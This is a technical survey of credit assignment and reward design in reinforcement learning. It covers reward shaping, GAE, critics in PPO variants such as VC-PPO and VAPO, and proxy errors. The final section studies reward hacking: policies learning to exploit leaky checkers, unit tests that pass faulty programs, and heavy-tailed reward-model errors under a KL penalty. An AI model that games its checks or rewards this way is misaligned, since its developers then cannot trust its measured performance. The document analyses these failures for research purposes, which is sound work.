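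*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also varies the baseline from token to token, but without a critic. At each position, it averages the group's rewards, giving more weight to answers whose gradients have been large up to that point. With groups of 4, training matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. The baseline is unbiased in theory, but the version they compute includes the answer's own reward, which they call a negligible bias of order $1/N$ for a group of $N$. This bias is harder to dismiss when $N$ is 4, especially because the weights differ between answers, so it doesn't reduce to one common factor as it does for the group mean.

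### The bicycle and the potential

Shaped rewards are riskier than baselines because they reward the policy for intermediate behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a reward for approaching it. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Suppose an agent earns a point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap that takes it ten metres closer and ten metres back earns ten points, and the agent can ride as many laps as time allows.

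Ng, Harada and Russell gave the standard remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer picks any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, such as an estimate of how near the goal is. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their theorem says that adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. Over an episode that starts in $s_1$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$, the extra rewards form a telescoping sum, in which each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

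$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, and the policy can't influence it. For the bicycle, with $\gamma = 1$, riding away from the goal now subtracts exactly as much reward as riding towards it added, so a full lap earns nothing. The same cancellation means that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change.

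The theorem's converse is that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that other safe rewards can exist in a particular environment.

The guarantee applies to totals rather than to individual steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small step forward can receive a negative shaping reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the potential rises from 50 to 50.5, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005.

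### How the guarantee breaks

The easiest condition to overlook is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose the potential is a judge's estimate of the probability that a solution will succeed, $\gamma$ is 1, and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero. One policy always produces wrong but convincing solutions that the judge rates at 0.9 when they end. Another is right 60% of the time, but its finished solutions are rated at 0.2. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both, the first policy scores 0.9 and the second 0.8 (0.6 + 0.2), so training favors the policy that is always wrong. Müller and Kudenko stress that the condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. For a language model, that would include answers that reach the maximum length.

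Even a constant bonus can break the rule, because adding $c$ to the reward at every step is the same as using a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$, which isn't zero at the end. A bonus of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens, ten times the reward for a right answer.

Potentials that depend on the action need a correction too, because they no longer shift every action's value equally. Behboudian and colleagues found that a published method omitted this correction while learning a potential from arbitrary advice as the agent trains. In that method, an action's shaped value differs from its true value by the action's current potential, not its initial one. The agent can therefore settle on a worse policy even if the potential starts at zero, although the method's inventors had argued that starting at zero made it safe. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, it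 no longer learned faster from good advice.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when such guarantees hold in modern training systems. The classical theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. For example, if a system stores old steps and reuses their rewards after the potential has changed, it may combine terms that no longer cancel.

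### A safe potential is only a baseline

The telescoping sum also limits how much noise shaping can remove. Suppose the algorithm scores each action by all the actual rewards that follow it, and the final potential is zero. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the algorithm scores the action at step $t$ by $R - \Phi(s_t)$. This gives the same update as using $\Phi(s_t)$ as a baseline.

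In outcome-only GRPO, adding potential-based shaping to an answer's score has no effect. All answers to a problem start from the same state, so shaping changes each answer's total score by the same $-\Phi(s_1)$, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

A baseline can remove the noise from earlier decisions, but not from later ones. In the 100-decision example, even the exact value function can't predict the random choices that follow the first decision, so the variance of that decision's estimate stays at 99. To reduce the variance further, a designer has to collect more samples or replace some of the later rewards with a proxy's prediction. Using the proxy requires fewer samples, but its errors bias the estimate.

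Shaping can still change the speed of learning in algorithms that build up value estimates one step at a time. In these algorithms, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the initial estimates, which affects what the agent tries first. The benefit can depend heavily on those initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the best possible potential, the value function of the best policy, in a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps, but with 0.01 it converged quickly.

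Preventing an intermediate signal from changing the best policy can remove what made the signal useful. Forbes and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. None of the existing methods for making the bonus safe in this sense did better than the plain bonus, which lacks that protection. Their own method did better by adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action is best. Its proof uses the true optimal values, but in practice the method uses critics' estimates.

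### Advantages are safe step rewards, and Q-values need not be

Many step-level signals for language models estimate how likely a solution is to succeed after each step. That probability is a Q-value, the expected future reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value of the state before the action. Jia and colleagues show that the signal is safe to use as a reward only after this subtraction.

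Take any fixed policy $\mu$, with value function $V^\mu$. Its advantage for an action is

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V^\mu(s_{t+1})\big] - V^\mu(s_t)$$

This is the ordinary reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^\mu$ as the potential and no discounting. The intermediate values cancel over an episode, so a policy $\pi$ trained on these rewards has an expected total of $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. $J(\mu)$ is constant, so the best policy is unchanged, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

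Q-values don't cancel. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second action earns 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy $\mu$ goes to b and always makes the worse choice at the second step, so under $\mu$ the value of b is 0 and the value of c is 1/2. The table compares the two routes when the learner makes the better second choice.

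| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner trained on Q-values goes through c because it collects part of c's value on arrival and the full reward again on the next step. It loses a third of the available reward by doing so. Longer solutions make this double counting worse. If the chance of success stays at 0.9, each extra line earns another 0.9 in Q-values but nothing in advantages. A designer can still use Q-values to calculate advantages, but adding them up as rewards is a mistake.

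The result holds exactly only when the advantages are exact. When they are estimated, Jia and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity that grows linearly with the horizon and with the square root of the coverage ratio. An estimate that is accurate on old data may therefore fail once training leads the policy to states that are rare in that data. Process reward models, which learn their step scores from examples, have the same problem.

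### Buying step-level credit with extra rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that value networks were barely better than chance at comparing alternative steps in a solution. Their method estimates advantages by sampling instead of using a value network. The policy writes several new continuations from a point in its solution, and the share that reach the right answer is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point. A step's advantage is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it.

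On the MATH and GSM8K problem sets, VinePPO outperformed PPO with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less wall-clock time. If both figures come from the same comparison, each VinePPO update took about three times as long as a PPO update. The published version of *VinePPO* (2025) also reports higher test accuracy at a given training accuracy, so the gain wasn't just a better fit to the training problems.

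Writing eight continuations before each of ten steps produces as much text as 44 full solutions, all to assign credit within one solution. This may not be the best use of the computation. In the step-four example, eight continuations before the step and eight after it reduce the variance of one episode's update from 0.04 to 0.013. Ten more full attempts would have used about as much text and reduced the variance to 0.004. The continuations don't require computing gradients, since the policy doesn't train on them, but outperforming PPO doesn't show that they work better than a larger batch.

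*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu) presents another way to assign token-level credit without a value network. The method organises the sampled answers into a tree, so answers that share an opening provide evidence about that opening, much as they do implicitly in GRPO.

### Learning from where successful episodes went

A robot can't return to an earlier moment as easily as a language model can. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compare past successes with past failures. Let $d_t^+(s,a)$ be the share of successful episodes that were in state $s$ and took action $a$ at step $t$, and $d_t^-(s,a)$ the same share for failed episodes. The reward is

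$$r_t(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + w\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{d_t^+(s,a)}{d_t^-(s,a)}\right)$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $w$ is the proxy weight and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. States and actions that are more common in successes earn a bonus, and those more common in failures a penalty. Robots rarely see exactly the same state twice, so in practice a classifier learns to tell the two kinds of episode apart, and its output gives the ratio.

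Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy maximising this reward also maximises the outcome reward, for any positive $w$ and $\beta$ and any set of past episodes. The proof requires deterministic transitions and exact counts. An action that makes success impossible can't appear in a successful episode, so that action and every action after it receive the minimum reward, $-w\beta$ per step. A route to success receives at least the minimum at every step, plus 1 for succeeding, so its total reward is always higher.

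This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies. The theorem protects only the best policy, and even that protection can fail by chance. Suppose every past episode took an action that succeeds 40% of the time, and an untried action would succeed 60% of the time. The familiar action is equally common in successes and failures, so its bonus is 0. Under the paper's convention, the untried action gets the minimum bonus, which is −1 with the settings for the main simulated experiments ($w = 0.05$, $\beta = 20$). If success then earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1, and failure gives −1, the average total is 0.2 for the familiar action and −0.2 for the untried one. The policy would have to explore despite the reward to discover the better action.

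The experiments are still encouraging. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the method learned faster than outcome-only training and several other shaping methods, and its final success rates exceeded 80%. On three further tasks it reached about 90%, while the alternatives didn't improve the policy at all. With π0, a robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, it needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success on four tasks. On a real robot arm, it passed 80% on all three tasks, including two that outcome-only training failed to learn. Each point on the real-robot curves averages only 20 trials, so a measured 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That error is too small to explain the gap on the two tasks that outcome-only training failed to learn.

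Tsao and colleagues train the classifier on equal numbers of examples from successes and failures. Sampling in proportion to how often each occurs would make it effectively estimate a Q-function instead. Balanced sampling was essential for learning on three of seven tasks in one kitchen. They suggest applying the method to language models next. But nearly every long solution is a new text, so exact counts would give almost all solutions the minimum bonus, and the method would depend on how well the classifier generalises.

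## How does a learned critic exchange noise for bias?

### Bootstrapping

A baseline leaves the noise from later steps in place. Bootstrapping removes some of it by replacing rewards that haven't arrived yet with a critic's prediction of them. One step after an action, the algorithm can already compute the one-step error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic, $r_t$ is any reward received at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting, $\delta_t$ is the reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. If the critic is exactly right, the average of $\delta_t$ is the action's advantage.

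The model that scored step four at 0.76 and 0.24 was a learned critic, and its update had no variance but a lasting bias.

Many algorithms also bootstrap when they train the critic. They train its prediction for one state towards its own prediction for a later state, instead of waiting for the final result. An error in one prediction can then spread to others before it reaches the policy.

### Generalized advantage estimation

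An algorithm can also wait for a few real rewards before it turns to the critic. Adding up $k$ successive one-step errors, each discounted by its distance, makes the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l} = \left(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}\right) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

This estimate combines $k$ observed rewards with the critic's prediction of all later rewards. As $k$ grows, it depends more on the observed rewards and less on the critic.

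Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed, averages the estimates for all values of $k$. The one-step estimate gets weight $1-\lambda$, the two-step estimate $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, the three-step estimate $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, so the average simplifies to

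$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1 all the predictions cancel except $-V(s_t)$, which leaves the observed rewards minus a baseline.

To see where the bias comes from, write the critic as the true value plus an error, $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, and take $\gamma = 1$. The average estimate for an action is then

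$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l+1})\big]$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and adds no bias. The last term is a weighted sum of the critic's errors in the states that follow. At λ = 1, the last term is zero for any critic. Below 1, it is generally zero only if the critic is right, although errors that don't depend on the chosen action also add no bias.

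The 100-decision example shows how much noise this can remove. The remaining choices average zero, so an exact critic would predict the running total. A flawed critic might predict 0.3 too high after the policy chooses A at the first decision and 0.3 too low after it chooses B. The true effect of A is 1. The table gives the variance and bias of the estimate from a single episode.

| λ | Variance | Bias if the error lasts one step | Bias if it lasts until the result |
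|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 9.3 | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| 0.99 | 42.5 | 0.003 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cuts the variance by a factor of more than ten. If the critic's error disappears at the next step, the change adds almost no bias, and by the crossover formula λ = 0.95 is more accurate for up to about 400,000 episodes. If the error persists until the result, λ = 0.95 is more accurate for only up to about 1,000 episodes. The right λ therefore depends on how long the critic's errors last as well as how large they are.

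The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but it biases the estimate even when the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably for this reason.

### Shaping followed by a steeper discount

When the critic is used as the potential, the one-step error $\delta_t$ equals the reward after potential-based shaping. Schulman and colleagues therefore describe GAE as shaping the rewards with the critic, then summing them with the discount $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$.

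The shaping theorem covers adding potentials to the reward, but not the steeper discount applied afterwards. With the original discount, the potentials cancel and leave a baseline. The steeper discount stops them from cancelling completely, which lowers the variance and introduces bias.

An action may change the expected reward many steps later, and a steep discount on the original rewards would discard that effect. Shaping the rewards with the exact value function moves the whole effect to the step where the action occurs. The later shaped rewards then average zero whatever the action was, so discounting them steeply removes only noise. An approximate critic moves only part of the effect to that step, and a steep discount loses some of the rest.

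Rewards more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away count for little in the estimate. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, the best results came from $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. At the lower end of both ranges, the estimate covers about 20 steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated time. The robot still learned a fast, stable gait, so the critic must have supplied much of the information about longer-term effects. Relying on the critic completely, at λ = 0, introduced bias that Schulman and colleagues called "prohibitively large". On a task where the robot had to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

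The order of the updates matters too. Schulman and colleagues computed the policy's update before refitting the critic to the same episodes. If the critic had first fitted those episodes perfectly, every one-step error would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing.

### Fast progress and a worse finish

Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put the tradeoff into a bound on the critic's own error. They studied a critic that learns the values of a fixed policy in rounds. In each round the learner collects $n$ new episodes from every state. It then sets each prediction to the average of the first $k$ rewards plus the old prediction for the state reached after $k$ steps. If $\Delta_t$ is the largest error in any state after round $t$, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-q$

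$$\Delta_t \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/q)}{n}} \;+\; \gamma^k\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

The first term is the noise in $k$ observed rewards, and it grows with $k$. The second is the error left over from the old predictions, and it shrinks as $k$ grows.

Repeating the update makes the error bound fall exponentially and then level off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 3{,}000$, $q = 0.1$ and a starting error of 1, looking 25 steps ahead lowers the bound to 0.76 after one round, but the bound levels off at 0.74. Looking one step ahead lowers it only to 0.95 after one round, but it falls below the 25-step bound in the seventh round and levels off at 0.48. Kearns and Singh found the same pattern in simulations of a five-state ring, where looking further ahead sped up learning but led to a larger final error. The levelling off depends on using a fixed number of new episodes per round,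 which resembles training with a constant learning rate.

They recommend starting with a large $k$ or λ, while the critic is poor, and lowering it as the critic improves. Experiments on policies suggest the opposite. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated walker that sometimes started on the ground and had to get up. The walker learned quickly at first with a slightly biased estimate (λ = 0.97), but larger values of λ gave better final performance. They reason that a poor policy benefits from any consistent update in roughly the right direction, whereas a good one needs an accurate gradient to improve further.

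The two findings are compatible because they concern different learners. Kearns and Singh hold the policy fixed and ask how quickly the critic's predictions improve. Rajeswaran and colleagues measure the policy itself, and the best λ changes as the policy improves. Their result supports raising λ during training, but it comes from only one task.

### How a policy finds its critic's mistakes

Even a critic whose errors average zero can mislead an algorithm that picks the action with the highest rating. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why. Suppose a model can write any of five next lines, each of which leads to a right answer half the time. The critic's error on each line is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1. The highest of the five ratings then averages 0.567 instead of 0.5, because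 the maximum tends to select a line that the critic overrates. For $n$ equally good options and errors between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the average excess is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is 0.033 for two options and 0.09 for twenty.

Thrun and Schwartz studied Q-learning, an algorithm that trains its rating of each action towards the highest rating available in the next state, so the excess can accumulate. After ten such choices without discounting, it would reach 0.67, and the critic would predict a 117% chance of success. In one of their robot simulations, predictions often exceeded the correct values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. Thrun and Schwartz suggested using λ above 0, because observed rewards don't contain the critic's errors.

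Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that a similar bias can arise in policy gradient methods, even though these don't take an explicit maximum. Suppose the same policy is given two alternative small updates, one based on the critic's estimates and one based on the true values. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first updated policy as for the second, while the true value is at least as high for the second as for the first. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, it must overestimate the first, unless all these values are exactly equal. The policy then takes the overestimated actions more often, which can reinforce the error. In the paper's tests on two simulated robots, the critic's predictions were clearly higher than the actual returns.

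Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions as the training target. In the five-line example, the line the first critic rates highest has an average rating of 0.567. If a second critic with independent errors rated that line, its rating would average 0.5. In practice the critics share training data, so their errors overlap, and a second rating alone doesn't remove the excess. Taking the lower rating would give an average of 0.495 if the errors were independent, a slight underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because a policy avoids underrated actions, so these errors don't spread the way overestimates do. However, the policy may also neglect a good action that both critics underrate.

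PPO weights sampled tokens by their estimated advantages rather than following the critic's gradient directly. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so overrating a phrase doesn't bias the update. At a lower λ, a phrase that raises the critic's prediction by 0.3 without improving the solution immediately gets that 0.3 added to its advantage. If the prediction falls back 100 tokens later, hardly any of that drop is subtracted from the phrase's advantage.

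### Why ordinary PPO failed on long answers

At λ = 0.95, a common setting for PPO, a one-step error 100 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so a final reward that far away contributes only 0.6% of its size. Robots often receive a reward at every step, so even a 20-step window contains real rewards. But a language model rewarded only at the end has none in that window until it has nearly finished. For most of a long answer, the estimated advantage therefore consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's predictions.

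In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, the answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. The reward did not favor short answers, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

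The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, as is common. A reward model learns to score an answer at its final token and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the answer simply because the answer was becoming more complete. Each rise produced a positive one-step error. Early tokens had more of these rises after them, so their advantages were too high and the policy learned to favour them. Yuan and colleagues don't derive how favouring early tokens leads the policy to stop sooner, but correcting the critic did stop the collapse.

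That correction, value pretraining, is the first of two repairs in their method, VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they freeze it, use it to generate answers and train the critic to predict the final rewards. The critic soon learns the right range of values and then, more slowly, which tokens improve the chances of success. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150, and the researchers suspect that the longest run overfitted.

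VC-PPO's other repair changes the critic's training targets. At λ = 0.95, the final reward contributes almost nothing to the targets for early tokens, which consist mainly of the critic's own predictions. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic with λ = 1, directly on final results, while the policy keeps a lower λ. Schulman and colleagues had tried both kinds of target for their robots' critics and noticed no difference, but their robots received rewards throughout each episode.

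Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use a critic trained with a different λ without additional bias, which is true of the critic's role as a baseline. But a λ below 1 for the policy still causes bias, because the bootstrapped part of the estimate contains the critic's errors. Training the critic on final results reduces this bias by making those errors smaller.

The headline result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% on AIME problems, but the two figures come from different settings. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, while VC-PPO reached its best score with about 16,000. (The results table gives that score as 48.8%.)

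| Method | AIME, 8,000-token limit | AIME, 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

At the same limit, the repairs raised PPO from 5.6% to 41.9%. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller and didn't extend much beyond mathematics, the subject of most of the training data. At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GRPO scored 49.4%. The two were almost equal on competitive programming.

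One experiment tested bootstrapping directly by varying the policy's λ while the critic learned from final results. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The unbiased setting, λ = 1, did worst, so some bias clearly helped in this experiment. Even at λ = 0.99, the policy relies heavily on the critic here, because a final reward reaches a token 1,000 steps earlier at only 0.004% of its size.

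The separate test of the second repair is less informative. Without that repair, VC-PPO also scored 29.4%, and two other scores match the λ = 1 run exactly. The test probably used λ = 1 for both policy and critic, in which case it doesn't show what happens when the critic learns with a low λ.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the answer

Better evidence on that point comes from Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company. VAPO keeps both repairs and also sets the policy's λ according to the length $\ell$ of each answer:

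$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The estimate's window is about $1/(1-\lambda) = 0.05\,\ell$ tokens, or a twentieth of the answer. A token one window from the end receives about 37% of the final reward, but the first token of a long answer receives about two billionths. So VAPO scales the window with the answer's length but still depends on the critic for most of the text.

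VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. Published results for the same base model were 47 with GRPO and 50 with DAPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, to 33 when the critic and policy used the same λ, and to 45 when the policy used a fixed λ. The critic's training therefore mattered more than the exact λ for the policy.

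The ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, including an extra term that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that term, VAPO scored 54, which leaves a smaller gap. Yue and colleagues mention an earlier PPO system that used complete outcomes instead of GAE and performed about as well as GRPO and DAPO. That result and the drop at λ = 1 in the VC-PPO experiment suggest that a critic may add little if the algorithm uses it only as a baseline.

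### Critics in 2026

Long agent tasks have given developers another reason to use critics, because GRPO must wait for the slowest of several attempts at a task before comparing them. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train on one attempt per task and use a critic to reduce the resulting noise. They trace most of the instability to how the policy and critic depend on each other. To reduce it, they update the two at different rates, freeze part of the critic, and pretrain the critic on much more data. When computing one-step errors, they also leave out text from the environment, such as a program's output, because the policy didn't choose those tokens.

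Learned critics are still a weak point at the start of training. *Li²SAO* (2026) identifies its central problem as the errors that an uncalibrated critic introduces into GAE when large-scale pretraining is unavailable. Other developers rely less on bootstrapping. For example, BPCO, a recent method described in *SPO++* (2026), limits the range of the critic's predictions and trains the critic on complete outcomes.

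The form of the critic may also matter. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares ordinary critics, which output a number directly, with generative critics, which use a language model's ability to write text. The generative critics improved more as the models grew and gave better results in long training runs. Both kinds learned from fewer samples than methods without a critic.

Learning from few attempts per task doesn't require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses one attempt per task and no critic, and reports that the method scales to long training runs and large models. Choi and colleagues compared PPO's token-level critic with their small linear model, which doesn't bootstrap. On seven mathematics benchmarks, PPO averaged 49.3% and their method averaged 50.1%. The critic's finer credit assignment gave no visible advantage on these benchmarks, though it used far more computing resources.

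*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, suggests that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long tasks in a computer terminal. PPO generally led when batches were small. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping and matched versions that used it lightly. The crossover formula predicts this pattern when one signal is noisy and the other is biased. The crossover came at larger batches on longer and more complex tasks, so a critic that is a poor choice for short mathematics problems may still be worth training for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

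## When does training exploit a proxy's errors?

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Some scoring errors change from one attempt to the next. If a checker misreads a random one in five answers, it may fail an answer today and pass the same answer tomorrow, and over many attempts the mistakes cancel. Other errors recur whenever the model produces a particular output. Unit tests that miss a bug will pass the same faulty program every time the model writes it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) calls this a "standing reward" for that program. Random errors add variance, whereas recurring errors add bias, and training can move the policy towards the outputs they wrongly reward.

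The two kinds of error can have opposite effects at the same error rate. In step four of the ten-step problem, substituting succeeds 80% of the time, expanding succeeds 20% of the time, and the true gradient is 0.15. If the checker reverses a random 40% of its marks, the average update shrinks to 0.03 but still favours substituting.

Suppose instead that the checker never rejects a right answer but accepts every wrong answer that comes from expanding, perhaps because those mistakes fall within its rounding tolerance. It also gets 40% of its marks wrong. But expanding now always earns 1, while substituting earns 0.8 on average, so the average update is −0.05 and the model learns to expand. By the time it always expands, its measured success has risen from 90% to 100%, while its true success has fallen from 50% to 20%. The checker now gets 80% of its marks wrong, although it hasn't changed.

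The bias of a proxy depends on both the proxy and the policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation against a learned proxy also pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data.

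### The best of a thousand outputs

Fixed errors can mislead even if they average zero. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proxy scores each output by adding an independent error from the same distribution to its quality, and the error is the same every time that output is scored. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the highest score on average, or about 2.3.

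The error averages zero across all 1,000 outputs, but 2.3 in the winner. For the same reason, a critic overrates whichever of several lines it scores highest. If each scoring had a new, independent error, a developer could score each output 100 times, average the scores and pick a winner with a quality of about 3.2, almost the best available. If the errors are fixed, scoring again gives the same scores and winner.

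Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For independent normal quality $V$ and error $X$, both with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X=u] \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\;u$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the error would raise the winner's score to about 7.2 but lower its quality to about 1.4. Under this formula, though, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selecting harder wastes effort but doesn't lower expected quality.

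### When extreme errors are common

That reassurance depends on extreme errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. For example, suppose an error's size exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1, and errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. The table compares this with normally distributed errors.

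| Outputs to choose from | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting outputs by proxy score improves quality at first, but stronger selection undoes the gain. The highest-scoring of a million outputs is almost always one of ordinary quality with a very large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of an unselected output as the score threshold rises. If the errors are independent with sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality instead rises without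 limit.

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. They prove that under heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily large increase in average score with arbitrarily small divergence. It can add 1 to its average score by producing an output with an error of size $t$ about once in every $t$ attempts. In the heavy-tailed example, this requires about 0.007 units of divergence for an error of 1,000, and less for a larger error. In the normal example, adding 1 to the average score requires at least 0.25 units, and half of the increase is real quality.

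The reward models they tested looked safer than this. Scores for 16,000 answers from a language model were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used the string in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by about 0.02 but add 13 units of divergence. The reward models were small, and the search may have missed worse strings.

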